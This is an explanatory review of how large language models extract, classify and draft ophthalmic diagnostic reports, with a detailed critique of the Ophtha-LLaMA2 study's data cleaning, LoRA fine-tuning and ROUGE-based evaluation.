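# Reliability and clinical safety of large language models that draft or classify ophthalmic diagnostic reports

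## What does a language model do with an eye-clinic report?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and ophthalmologists (eye doctors) have begun to test them on eye-clinic reports. Every scan, photograph and visual field test produces a report, which someone must read and interpret before deciding what to do for the patient. Since 2023, researchers have tried language models on nearly every part of that work, from copying numbers off a printout to drafting the diagnosis and choosing the lens for a cataract operation. These tasks vary in difficulty, and even more in how much a wrong answer could harm the patient.

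### From the test to the decision

In a typical but invented case, a 72-year-old man notices that door frames look bent when he covers his left eye. A technician scans both eyes with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to build cross-sectional pictures of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The device measures the retina's thickness and prints the values under OD (*oculus dexter*, the right eye) and OS (*oculus sinister*, the left eye). A doctor then looks at the pictures and writes the findings, which describe what the test shows before anyone makes a diagnosis. Here they are "fluid under the retina OD, none OS". The impression states the conclusion, in this case "active wet macular degeneration OD". In this disease, abnormal blood vessels leak under the centre of the retina. The treatment decision follows from the impression, and here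 it is to start a course of injections into the right eye soon.

Radiologists divide their reports in the same way, according to *Chatbots in Radiology*, an overview of language models in medical imaging. Eye-clinic reports are less uniform, but their content is similar. Physicians following the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Documenting the Interpretation and Report* (2024) note the findings (including anything expected but not seen), whether the condition is better or worse, and any result that calls for a change in treatment. The trade magazine Retinal Physician adds the test's reliability and a comparison with earlier tests, which a model cannot make if it receives only a single report.

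Doctors also use OCT in glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, to measure the layer of nerve fibres that thins as the disease advances. They usually pair it with a visual field test, in which the patient stares at a fixed point and presses a button whenever a dim light appears somewhere else. The machine measures how sensitive each part of the field is and prints a map of the weak spots, along with summary numbers such as the mean deviation (how far overall sensitivity lies from normal) and figures for how reliably the patient responded. Doctors use the two tests together to diagnose glaucoma, set treatment targets and follow the disease over the years.

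Three other tests supply reports for language models. Fundus photography produces a colour photograph of the retina and the head of the optic nerve. In fluorescein angiography, a technician photographs the back of the eye after an injection of fluorescent dye, which makes leaking or blocked vessels visible. Meibomian gland imaging uses an infrared camera to photograph the inner surface of the eyelids, where these glands make the oil that keeps tears from evaporating. Gaps in the rows of glands suggest one common form of dry eye.

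### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model handles text in small pieces. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. In *How to use large language models in ophthalmology*, Kleinig, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe such models as a complex form of predictive text. This process does not check finished sentences against the patient's scan, so the output can include statements the input does not support (fabrications, often called hallucinations) or leave out relevant findings (omissions). Kleinig and colleagues warned of both in medical letters drafted with ChatGPT.

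A vision-language model has an extra component that converts an image into a form the language component can process alongside words. Either type of model is a general model when people use it as supplied, without further training on eye-clinic data. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task or field, which makes outputs like those examples more likely.

In *Image-Quality–Aware Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Automated Structured OCT Report Generation*, Jalili, Gavhane and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 Vision-Instruct, a vision-language model from Meta, on some 40,000 OCT scans of the area around the optic nerve. They paired each scan with the same short instruction and the report they wanted the model to produce. This report either gave a diagnosis of healthy or glaucoma and listed the sectors where the nerve fibre layer was thin, or used a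 fixed sentence to reject an unusable scan. They adjusted only the model's language component. Before this training, the model often labelled every scan healthy and usable, even with a detailed prompt. Afterwards, it produced reports in the right format and detected 93% of the glaucoma in the test set.

The training examples also limit what a model can learn. Jalili and colleagues excluded patients with suspected glaucoma to avoid ambiguous labels, and counted borderline thickness as normal. Their model was therefore not trained to identify uncertain cases, which are common in glaucoma clinics.

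### Four tasks

Studies of language models and eye reports cover at least four tasks, which are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs.

In extraction, the model turns a report into a list of values. Zaidi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models unlock discrete data in ophthalmic diagnostic reports?*, ran 20 visual field and OCT reports through OpenAI's GPT-4o five times each, using two ways of asking. With a detailed written prompt, the model got every value right. When it had to fill in a predefined form instead, its accuracy on one type of OCT report averaged 98%, because it put some left-eye values in the right-eye fields and vice versa. These laterality errors are hard to catch because both numbers are real and plausible. In the case of the man with the bent door frames, a swap could lead to an injection in the healthy eye or suggest that the diseased eye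 had recovered. A trained research assistant also made mistakes, with a first transcription of the same reports that was between 95% and 100% accurate, depending on the report type.

Classification takes a written report or letter and returns a category. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage*, Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues (2026) had five systems sort 3,831 Portuguese referrals into 16 groups by symptom. In *Uncovering Language Disparity of ChatGPT on Retinal Vascular Disease Classification*, ChatGPT classified the text of angiography reports by disease. A wrong category harms patients mostly by delaying their care. A patient whose retina is detaching can end up in the queue for routine appointments, and staff who see only the label have no reason to check it.

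A third group of models drafts the impression from findings that a person has written. Ophtha-LLaMA2, which was fine-tuned on eye-clinic reports, is one example. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an OpenAI model on about 60,000 medical letters for a similar task, writing the closing summary. These models never receive the image, so if the doctor overlooked a haemorrhage, the impression will omit it too. The model can also attach the wrong diagnosis to correct findings, and a colleague in a hurry may read only the impression and treat the patient accordingly.

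The most ambitious task is to write the whole report from the image. *FFA-GPT*, a system from 2024, drew on 654,343 angiography images and 9,392 reports; three ophthalmologists who checked its drafts put accuracy at 68.3% and completeness at 62.3%. In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked senior ophthalmologists to rate reports on OCT scans without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The ophthalmologists judged only 4 of ChatGPT-4o's 28 reports correct. The model repeatedly described fluid under the retina that was not there. Such fluid is a reason to give injections into the eye, so reporting it falsely could lead to a course of unnecessary injections, while missing it could lead to loss of sight. Because there are no human-written findings to compare the draft with, a clinician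 can check it only by going back to the scan.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Researchers judge whether these outputs are wrong by comparing them with a diagnosis or report called the reference standard. The quality of this standard varies a good deal. Holland and colleagues had two junior ophthalmologists grade each scan for the stage of macular degeneration and two senior ones settle the disagreements. Jalili and colleagues took their labels for nerve fibre thinning from the OCT device's software, and suspected that in some cases the model was closer to the truth than the label.

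Where the answer is yes or no, four counts describe the result. AlRyalat, Musleh and Kahook (2024), in *Evaluating the strengths and limitations of multimodal ChatGPT-4 in detecting glaucoma*, showed the model 400 fundus photographs, of which 40 came from eyes with glaucoma. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model's answer | Glaucoma (reference standard) | No glaucoma (reference standard) |
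|---|---|---|
| Likely glaucoma | 20 | 20 |
| Likely no glaucoma | 20 | 340 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 340 of 360, or 94.4%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 360 of 400, or 90%. A program that called every photograph healthy would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 40 diseased cases.

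Specificity tends to fall as sensitivity rises. When AlRyalat and colleagues cropped the first 200 photographs to the area around the optic nerve, sensitivity rose to 87.5% and specificity fell to 56.5%. The experiment dates from November 2023, so its results can't be applied to current models, but newer work shows the same trade-off. The fine-tuned model of Jalili and colleagues had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 65%, so it flagged roughly one healthy eye in three. In a screening programme, where most people are healthy, that would lead to many needless referrals.

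### Which tasks general models do reliably

*Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* (Wang, Lin and Yang, 2026) is the broadest survey of general models applied to eye tests. Wang, Lin and Yang searched three databases for studies published between January 2023 and July 2026, screened 722 records after removing duplicates, and kept 37 peer-reviewed studies. They sorted the evidence into extraction, interpretation (including diagnosis) and decision support (treatment and surgical planning). The models were generally most reliable at extraction, less reliable at interpretation and least reliable at treatment planning.

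Two of the studies mark the ends of that range. In *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports*, Tan (2025) uploaded images of 60 visual field reports to GPT-4o. The model copied the printed summary and reliability figures with 100% accuracy. In *Assessing GPT-4o in cataract surgery decision-making*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model written summaries of 74 patients (146 eyes) who had undergone cataract surgery and asked which type of artificial lens each should receive. It chose an appropriate type in 37.8% of cases, compared with 72.1% for 13 surgeons.

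The lens figures need some care because the reference standard was an expert consensus that could accept more than one lens for a patient and did not consider patients' vision after surgery. The surgeons also agreed poorly among themselves, with a kappa of 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, the model overrecommended trifocal toric lenses, which focus at three distances and also correct astigmatism. It recommended them in 29.7% of cases, while surgeons chose them in 4.0%. Only 9.1% of its results for that lens type were appropriate, compared with 90.0% for the simple monofocal lens. Elaborate lenses can cause glare and halos, and exchanging one requires a second operation.

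Copying a number and choosing a lens are measured on different scales, so Wang and colleagues declined to pool results across studies. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence for the ranking of tasks. GPT-4o copied every figure correctly from 60 printouts but described the type of visual field defect correctly in only 73.3% of them. Its most common error was confusing the upper and lower halves of the field. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 10,076 multiple-choice questions about OCT images. The best score was 75.8% on questions about what is visible, 64.2% on linking it to anatomy and disease, and 42.9% on clinical judgement such as treatment and prognosis, where guessing would earn 25%. The commercial models in that test were small, fast versions, so the strongest current ones may well score higher, and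 the decline across the three kinds of question is more useful than the scores themselves.

This ranking is only a tendency, and some results run against it. Tan's model was right about the overall diagnosis in 96.7% of reports, far more often than it was about the defect on which a doctor would partly base that diagnosis. It probably relied on the printed indices, one of which already classifies the field as normal or abnormal. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of laser vision correction in 200 eyes, in which ChatGPT predicted with 98.4% sensitivity and 97.1% specificity which patients should not have surgery. This is decision support, but much of it consists of set formulas and risk scores. General models seem to do well when the answer is already printed or follows from a rule, and worse when the task requires interpreting an image or weighing a patient's wishes against a risk.

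Wang and colleagues excluded preprints, as well as studies centred on ophthalmic models that the investigators had developed or fine-tuned themselves. Where a paper tested both such a model and a general one, they counted only the general model's results. Their ranking therefore cannot show whether training on eye-clinic reports makes interpretation as reliable as extraction. That evidence has to come from studies of fine-tuned models.

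## What did the Ophtha-LLaMA2 study show?

*Ophtha-LLaMA2* (2023), a preprint by Zhao, Ling and colleagues, describes an early attempt to fine-tune a language model on eye-clinic reports. The researchers trained Llama 2, a general model that Meta had released five months earlier, to write a diagnosis from the text of a report. Much stronger models now exist, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The study's design still matters because it is the clearest case of a small set of reports from one source being used to support a broad claim about diagnosis.

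Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that Ophtha-LLaMA2 "exhibits satisfying accuracy and efficiency in ophthalmic disease diagnosis". Their evidence is ROUGE scores, which measure how many words a model's text shares with human-written text. How far those scores support the claim depends on which reports were used in the test and how well shared wording reflects diagnostic accuracy.

### From 73,790 cases to 7,065

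The data came from meibomian gland imaging, fundus examination and OCT. Before training, Zhao and colleagues removed duplicates and cases with a doubtful diagnosis. This cut the data from two of the three tests to about a twentieth of its original size and left the data from the third almost unchanged.

| Type of report | Cases collected | Samples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meibomian gland | 19,539 | 1,189 | 6.1% |
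| Fundus | 51,146 | 2,773 | 5.4% |
| OCT | 3,105 | 3,103 | 99.9% |
| Total | 73,790 | 7,065 | 9.6% |

Zhao and colleagues also report over one hundred thousand cases, but their own counts add up to 73,790. The model was given only 7,065 of these, so that number matters more for judging it.

OCT made up 4% of the cases collected but 44% of the samples kept after cleaning. Any average over the test set therefore gives OCT reports much more weight than they had in the original collection. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 90% of OCT reports and 60% of the others right would score about 73% on the cleaned data but about 61% on the original mix.

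Removing duplicates keeps the same report from appearing in both the training set and the test set, where the model could reproduce the answer from training without interpreting anything and score too high. But duplicates in a clinic are mostly from real patients whose reports happen to have the same wording, and reports on healthy eyes are the most likely to match. For example, if 700 of 1,000 fundus reports consist of the same sentence stating that the retina looks normal, and the other 300 describe various diseases in different words, removing duplicates leaves 301 reports, only one of which describes a healthy eye.

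A test on those 301 reports could barely measure specificity, because the result would be either 0% or 100%. A mistake on the standard healthy sentence would count as one error in 301, when in the clinic it would affect 700 patients out of 1,000. Conversely, a model that handles the common wording perfectly but makes mistakes on unusual reports would look worse in the test than in daily use. Researchers can avoid both distortions by removing duplicates from the training data only, or by weighting each distinct test report by the number of patients who received it.

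It is unclear how closely the Ophtha-LLaMA2 data resemble this example. The gland and fundus groups shrank sharply, which suggests that many of those reports had identical wording, but excluding doubtful diagnoses also removed some reports, and the totals don't show how many were removed for each reason. Either way, the 7,065 samples no longer reflect how often each disease is seen in the clinic.

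Leaving out doubtful diagnoses, by contrast, removes the hardest cases. When doctors can't agree on what a patient has, there is no firm reference standard, and a model learns nothing useful from training on an arbitrary label. Jalili and colleagues left out suspected glaucoma for the same reason. But the test then covers only patients whose diagnosis was already clear to the doctor who wrote the report, and a second opinion from a machine is least useful for these patients.

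In a hypothetical clinic where a fifth of cases are doubtful, a model that is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of doubtful ones has a true accuracy of 88%. Testing it without the doubtful cases would give 95%. The training set also lacks reports that end with "possible early glaucoma, repeat the test in six months", so the model is likely to give every patient a firm diagnosis. A panel of senior doctors can settle many disputed cases, as Holland and colleagues arranged for their OCT scans, and researchers can report the rest as a separate group.

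### A random split within one source

Zhao and colleagues randomly split the samples 6 to 4, into 4,239 reports for training and a generous 2,826 for testing. A random split guards against simple memorisation because the model was not trained on the exact test reports.

The Ophtha-LLaMA2 study can't show how well the model would handle reports from other sources, because the test reports came from the same source as the training reports. The two sets probably share templates, abbreviations and phrasing. If a department always writes "suggest follow-up" after a certain finding, the model learns to write it too, and doing so counts as success on the test.

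Splitting the data by report is also risky when patients return. Someone who comes every month for injections may have a dozen nearly identical OCT reports, and a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set. The model is then tested on a report that differs from a training example by one thickness value. Removing exact duplicates does not solve this, because the changed number makes each report unique.

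A later study of the same task in radiology dealt with the problem by splitting its data by patient rather than by report. Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, trained their model on reports from 102,172 patients at one San Francisco hospital and tested it on reports from 12,772 others. They also tested it at a second hospital, where the ROUGE scores were lower for all three types of scan.

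### Low-rank adaptation

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about 7 billion of them, and adjusting them all takes a lot of computer memory. Zhao and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues had developed it at Microsoft for much larger models (*LoRA*, 2021).

Most parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. When a piece of text passes through the model, the computer represents it as a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a weight matrix, *W*. In ordinary fine-tuning, every number in *W* may change. In LoRA, *W* stays frozen and the computer adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

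output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Only *A* and *B* change during training. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* might have 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and *A* 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added, but *A* and *B* together contain far fewer numbers than *W*. The 64 is the rank, which limits how varied the changes to *W* can be. *B* starts as all zeros, so the product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

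The saving is easy to work out. The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. The two thin ones together hold 2 × 4,096 × 64, or 524,288, which is a thirty-second as many. Llama 2 in the 7-billion version has 32 layers, and engineers usually apply LoRA to two matrices in each of them. These are the query matrix, which helps determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the value matrix, which helps determine what it takes from them. Using the formula of Hu and colleagues with the rank of 64 that Zhao and colleagues chose, the total is:

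2 × 64 matrices × 4,096 × 64 = 33,554,432

So training changes about 34 million numbers, or 0.5% of the model. (The two 64s have different meanings here. One is the number of matrices, two in each of 32 layers, and the other is the rank.)

This method lets a hospital train a model on its own modest machine, without sending patients' reports to an outside company. The hospital can also store the 34 million numbers separately and use them only for eye reports.

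Training only a small number of parameters doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on three language tasks. A higher rank doesn't necessarily help either. When they adapted the query and value matrices for a task that turns questions into database commands, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%, a difference well within the random variation between runs. They warned that a small rank might not be enough for every task, such as one in a language the original model had not learned.

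The 34 million adjustable numbers also amount to nearly 8,000 for each of the 4,239 training reports, enough in principle to store many of the reports' phrases. Models with such a high ratio often still work well on new text, so the ratio doesn't prove that Ophtha-LLaMA2 memorised its examples, but it does make the choice of test data more important.

The training goal in this kind of fine-tuning gives every piece of text in the example reports the same weight, so the word "no" in "no haemorrhage" counts as much as the word "the". A model can achieve most of the improvement on that goal by learning how the department usually phrases its conclusions. Getting the rare decisive word right adds only a little more.

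### How ROUGE scores a report

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. It comes from research on automatic summaries, where developers needed a quick way to compare thousands of machine-written summaries with human ones. The program compares the model's text with a reference text, here the diagnosis in the original report, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Three versions are in common use:

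- ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share.
- ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

In its recall form, each version divides the count by the number of words (or pairs) in the reference.

For example, a reference might read "no macular edema in the right eye", meaning the centre of the right retina is not swollen. It has seven words and six pairs of neighbouring words. The table shows the recall scores of three possible outputs.

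| Model's output | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macular edema in the right eye | The opposite | 6/7 (0.86) | 5/6 (0.83) | 6/7 (0.86) |
| no macular edema in the left eye | Wrong eye | 6/7 (0.86) | 4/6 (0.67) | 6/7 (0.86) |
| right macula shows no swelling | Correct | 2/7 (0.29) | 0/6 (0) | 1/7 (0.14) |

The first output reports a nonexistent swelling, which could lead to needless treatment, yet it scores three times as high on ROUGE-1 as the correct output. The correct output shares only "right" and "no" with the reference. Because these two words appear in the opposite order in the reference, ROUGE-L counts only one of them.

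Many programs report a combined score that also accounts for precision, the share of the output's words that appear in the reference. The false statement still scores higher on this measure because all six of its words are in the reference. Its precision is therefore perfect, and its combined ROUGE-1 score rises to 0.92, compared with 0.33 for the correct statement.

The example is deliberately extreme, but longer reports have a similar problem. If a model drops the word "no" from a 50-word report, ROUGE-1 recall falls by at most 0.02, the same as if it drops "the". Several harmless changes of phrasing would lower the score more than a single missing "no" that reverses the diagnosis.

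*Slit Lamp Report Generation and Question Answering* (2024), a study of reports from the slit lamp, the microscope that eye doctors use to examine the front of the eye, describes language scores as less dependable for medical conditions because disease names are infrequent in a report. The researchers therefore also used a hand-made dictionary to find the diseases named in each original and each generated report, and calculated sensitivity, specificity and accuracy from those. Two ophthalmologists graded 100 cases for completeness and correctness.

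There is also no fixed ROUGE score that counts as good. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Language Enhanced Model for Eye (LEME)*, tested one eye-specific model on several tasks and obtained a ROUGE-L of 0.82 for filling in blanks and 0.20 for completing the abstracts of research papers. The difference probably depends more on how many acceptable answers each task allows than on how much the model knows about eyes. Two ophthalmologists' independent reports on the same scan would not score 1.0 against each other either, and unless someone measures how closely such reports match, nobody knows what score a competent doctor would get.

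### What a score of 0.4866 can mean

Ophtha-LLaMA2 scored 0.4866 for ROUGE-1, 0.3886 for ROUGE-2 and 0.4514 for ROUGE-L on the test set. Llama 2 scored 0.0527 for ROUGE-1 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning raised that score about ninefold. Ophtha-LLaMA2 also outscored other language models, and Zhao and colleagues took these results as a sign that it was much better at diagnosis.

The ROUGE-1 score of 0.4866 is the average word overlap between the model's reports and the doctors', not the percentage of cases the model got right. An excellent model could get this score by being correct every time while sharing about half its words with the doctor. A dangerous one could get it by reproducing half of the diagnoses word for word and getting the other half completely wrong. A model that copies the department's stock phrases and often inserts the wrong disease could also score near 0.49.

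The ROUGE-2 score is about 80% as high as the ROUGE-1 score, which suggests that the words the model's output shares with the reference text mostly occur in shared phrases rather than scattered through the text. This is as expected if the model has learned a department's standard wording, but it could happen even if the model attached standard sentences to the wrong patients.

The very low score before fine-tuning is ambiguous for the same reason. A chat model that hasn't been fine-tuned often writes long, explanatory paragraphs, while a clinic's impression may be only a few words, so even a correct answer can have little overlap with the reference. The increase from 0.05 to 0.49 therefore combines improvements in diagnosis and format, which ROUGE cannot separate.

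A sister paper on chest imaging gives some idea of how large the effect of style can be. In *Radiology-Llama2*, which shares three authors with the eye study, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 to write impressions from radiology findings and asked two radiologists to rate the output of several models on ten reports from each of two collections. On a sample of ten examples, the fine-tuned model had a ROUGE-1 of 0.47 and ChatGPT had 0.08. Yet the radiologists rated ChatGPT slightly higher for relevance to the findings (49.5 against 46.5) and almost as high for being understandable (47 against 48.5). They gave the fine-tuned model the best marks for conciseness and clinical usefulness, so its higher ROUGE score accompanied qualities they valued, but the sixfold gap in word overlap corresponded to a small difference in most of the ratings.

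One of the printed examples shows how a concise style can hide an omission. The findings describe a stomach tube in a good position, a stomach that is no longer distended, and mild partial collapse at the base of both lungs. The fine-tuned model's impression mentions the tube and the stomach and adds that there is no evidence of pneumonia, but leaves out the collapse. ChatGPT's wordier answer includes it. A radiologist might reasonably consider so mild a finding too minor for the impression, but that is a clinical judgement that can't be made from a word count.

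Serapio and colleagues provide better evidence, because they collected ROUGE scores and clinical ratings on the same reports. Five chest radiologists read 60 impressions, 40 written by the model and 20 by a specialist, and edited them where they saw fit. The researchers then used ROUGE to compare each impression with its edited version. The model's drafts scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and the specialist's impressions 89, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). But the radiologists rated the model's drafts lower for clinical accuracy, giving them 3.56 out of 4 compared with 3.75 for the specialist's impressions (*p* = 0.009). They also changed about twelve words in each of the model's drafts and about six in each of the specialist's.

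With only 60 reports, the lack of a clear difference in ROUGE does not prove that the two were equal, and the ratings did show a difference in accuracy. In the draft with the lowest accuracy rating, the model named a different pattern of lung scarring from the one the readers saw. That error involved only a few words but could change a patient's care. Serapio and colleagues concluded that ROUGE sometimes reflects style better than clinical accuracy, and that researchers should not rely on it alone.

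The fine-tuned radiology model had a ROUGE-L of 46.5 on CT reports from the hospital where it was trained, very close to Ophtha-LLaMA2's 0.4514 (45.14 on the same scale). The similar scores don't show that Ophtha-LLaMA2 was also nearly as accurate as a specialist, because the evidence for the radiology model's accuracy came from the five readers, and the eye study had no such readers.

### The missing results

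Zhao and colleagues showed that a few thousand reports and a training method that takes little compute can make a general model write in the style of an eye clinic, including on reports it has not seen. That was a useful result in 2023. A tool that drafts text in the right format saves typing even if a doctor has to correct it.

The paper's claims go further. Its abstract calls the model "a valuable tool for ophthalmologists", and elsewhere the paper refers to clinical evaluations but gives no results from them. It doesn't state how many clinicians read the model's output, how many reports they read or how many errors they found. It gives no figure for diagnostic accuracy and no sensitivity or specificity for any disease, so a reader can't tell whether the model misses one case of macular edema in a hundred or one in three. The paper also includes no test on reports from another hospital.

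Zhao and colleagues discuss the limits of ROUGE in their paper. ROUGE was the standard measure for this kind of task at the time, and the radiology models available for comparison used it too. But the paper's conclusion about diagnosis doesn't take ROUGE's limits into account.

Some of the missing figures could have been calculated without new patients. The test set contained 2,826 reports, each with a diagnosis from the clinic. The researchers could have sorted the original and generated diagnoses into disease categories and counted the agreements, much as the slit-lamp group did. This would have given separate counts of missed cases and false alarms, as AlRyalat and colleagues' results do for glaucoma. Searching for disease names would not have been enough, since "no glaucoma" contains "glaucoma", so someone would have had to check a sample of the sorting by hand. Even then, the figures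 would only measure agreement with the original doctor, and a model that repeated that doctor's misreading of a scan would be counted as correct.

There appears to be no later version or follow-up study that adds clinicians' ratings or data from another hospital. The preprint's online record shows a single version, dated 8 December 2023, and the computer science bibliography dblp still listed the work only as a preprint in June 2024. When Gilson and colleagues reviewed eye-specific language models in 2024, they counted three and did not include Ophtha-LLaMA2. They criticised the evaluations of those three for relying mostly on data from the same source as the training data. For their own model they still used ROUGE-L as a main measure, but they added tests on outside material and had two ophthalmologists rate its answers.

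## Does fine-tuning on a small set of reports beat a general model?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model better at the task it was trained on. Whether the fine-tuned model beats a strong general model depends mostly on the task. Specialised training has clearly helped models interpret retinal scans, but on written reports a general model with good instructions often does about as well as a fine-tuned one. Most of the general models in these comparisons are now out of date.

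### What a few examples can teach

Models learn the format of a report very quickly. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write the impression of a chest X-ray report from its findings. Their best model's average score on six automatic text measures, including ROUGE, rose from 0.20 before this training to 0.48 after 8 examples, 0.53 after 512 and 0.65 after the full training set. Eight reports can't teach a model much about chest disease, so most of the early gain probably came from learning how long an impression should be and how radiologists phrase it. The same effect may explain much of the increase in Ophtha-LLaMA2's ROUGE score after fine-tuning.

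Earlier medical training made almost no difference on this measure. One model had already been trained on 282 billion tokens (pieces of text) from medical papers, guidelines and hospital notes, and another was Meta's general Llama 3.1. Both scored 0.63 after the full X-ray training. Either the task needs little medical knowledge beyond what a general model has, or the text measures don't detect that extra knowledge.

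Fine-tuning on a few examples can also teach a model local conventions. Kim, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LEME*, asked models to extract visual acuity (how sharply a patient sees, such as 20/40) from clinical notes at Yale. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of true values that the model finds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The general model Llama 3 scored 0.48 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after fine-tuning on 100 notes. Part of the gain came from learning the annotators' conventions. Under the strict scoring rule, "20/150 (no improvement with refraction)" was an error if the annotator had marked only "20/150". But the score also rose from 0.56 to 0.75 under a looser rule that accepted such answers.

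Models also learn which diagnosis usually follows from which finding, which works for common cases but fails on exceptions. Holland and colleagues trained RetinaVLM only on patients with age-related macular degeneration, where fluid in the retina usually means the wet form of the disease. The model then attributed all retinal fluid to wet macular degeneration, although a few patients showed signs of diabetic eye disease or other conditions.

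### Rare diseases and missing cases

A small archive may contain no examples of a rare disease. If a disease appears in one report in 5,000, the chance that a random set of 4,000 reports contains none is (1 − 1/5,000)^4,000, or about 45%. If the set contains one or two, the model has little to learn from, and it can do well in training by giving the common answer even for those reports.

A larger archive helps only if it contains more of the rare cases. Jalili, Gavhane and colleagues (2025) used 43,849 scans in *Glaucoma Detection and Structured OCT Report Generation*, an earlier paper on their glaucoma model, but few of the scans showed thinning of the nerve fibre layer on the side nearest the nose. The model was 89% to 94% accurate in the three nasal sectors, where always writing "no thinning" would have been right 92% to 95% of the time. It found only about half of the thinning in these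 sectors, compared with 90% in the lower temporal sector, where nearly half of the scans showed thinning.

### Memorisation, overfitting and forgetting

A model can also reduce its errors on the training examples by memorizing parts of them word for word. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* after fine-tuning Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale. The training improved diagnosis on 2,000 other records, where the model's first suggestion was correct 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

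The researchers then gave the model the opening of each training record and checked whether its continuation repeated 30 consecutive tokens from the original. It did so in 2.3% of cases with a 50-token opening and 28% with a 500-token opening, up from 0% and 7% before fine-tuning. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, mostly dates, ages and names. Li and colleagues had left these details in the records to measure the risk. Removing them first would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. In 200 outputs that resembled the original records, the researchers found another 98 sensitive details of kinds that standard de-identification doesn't cover, such as family relationships and histories of substance use.

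Overfitting occurs when a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Li and colleagues saw this in a medical version of Llama 3 that they trained on the same records. Its diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data and then fell, while the share of memorised text rose from 7.5% after the seventh pass to 11.6% after the tenth. Developers can avoid the loss of accuracy by stopping training when accuracy peaks on a separate set of cases. This doesn't prevent memorisation, which had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass.

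Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, since other tasks depend on the same parameters. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models in several fields, found that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities, including following instructions and understanding other languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. An eye-clinic model with this problem might write fluent reports but ignore an instruction to leave the diagnosis blank when a scan is unreadable.

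Blending a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of a general model can limit this loss. Lyu and colleagues did this with their medical model and the general Llama 3.1. On a test of following instructions, the medical model scored 0.22, the general model 0.53, and one blend 0.52, and that blend kept its medical knowledge. The general model had been specially trained to follow instructions, so forgetting doesn't explain the whole difference between it and the medical model. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), eight blended clinical models did at least as well as the original models on general tests in German. Blending takes little computing, but a developer who tests only the eye-clinic task won't notice the loss.

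### Models that read scans

The clearest advantage for specialised training comes from RetinaVLM, which Holland and colleagues trained in two parts. For the first, a language model generated about 409,000 questions and answers from tables of visible signs and patient details for 41,926 OCT scans. For the second, two ophthalmologists wrote detailed reports on only 330 of the scans, explaining how the signs related to the stage of disease. A language model turned these reports into another 71,000 questions and answers.

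The researchers then had several models classify each of 276 new scans into one of six disease stages. After the first part of the training, RetinaVLM had an F1 score of 0.33, close to ChatGPT-4o's 0.29. After the second part, it reached 0.63, compared with 0.78 for junior ophthalmologists. A few hundred reports made a large difference, but they were much more thorough than the notes in a typical clinic archive, and the model had already trained on tens of thousands of scans.

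The senior ophthalmologists' ratings of written reports followed a similar order. They judged 4 of ChatGPT-4o's 28 reports correct, compared with 18 for RetinaVLM and 25 for junior ophthalmologists. With so few reports, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two models is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

RetinaVLM's results were less convincing for identifying patients who needed urgent treatment. Among 95 referred patients, it identified 23 of the 29 urgent cases, three more than the junior ophthalmologists. But it also marked 17 non-urgent patients as urgent, compared with only two for the ophthalmologists. In many of these cases, it described the scan accurately but failed to apply the referral rules in its instructions.

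The glaucoma model of Jalili and colleagues also improved greatly on its starting point, which was very low. It diagnosed 86% of the test scans correctly, or 81% when they analysed mild and more advanced glaucoma separately. About three-quarters of the test scans showed glaucoma, so always answering "glaucoma" would have scored about 75%, and always answering "healthy" about 25%. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 often called every scan healthy, but the researchers illustrated this with examples and gave no accuracy figure. They did not compare their model with a stronger general one.

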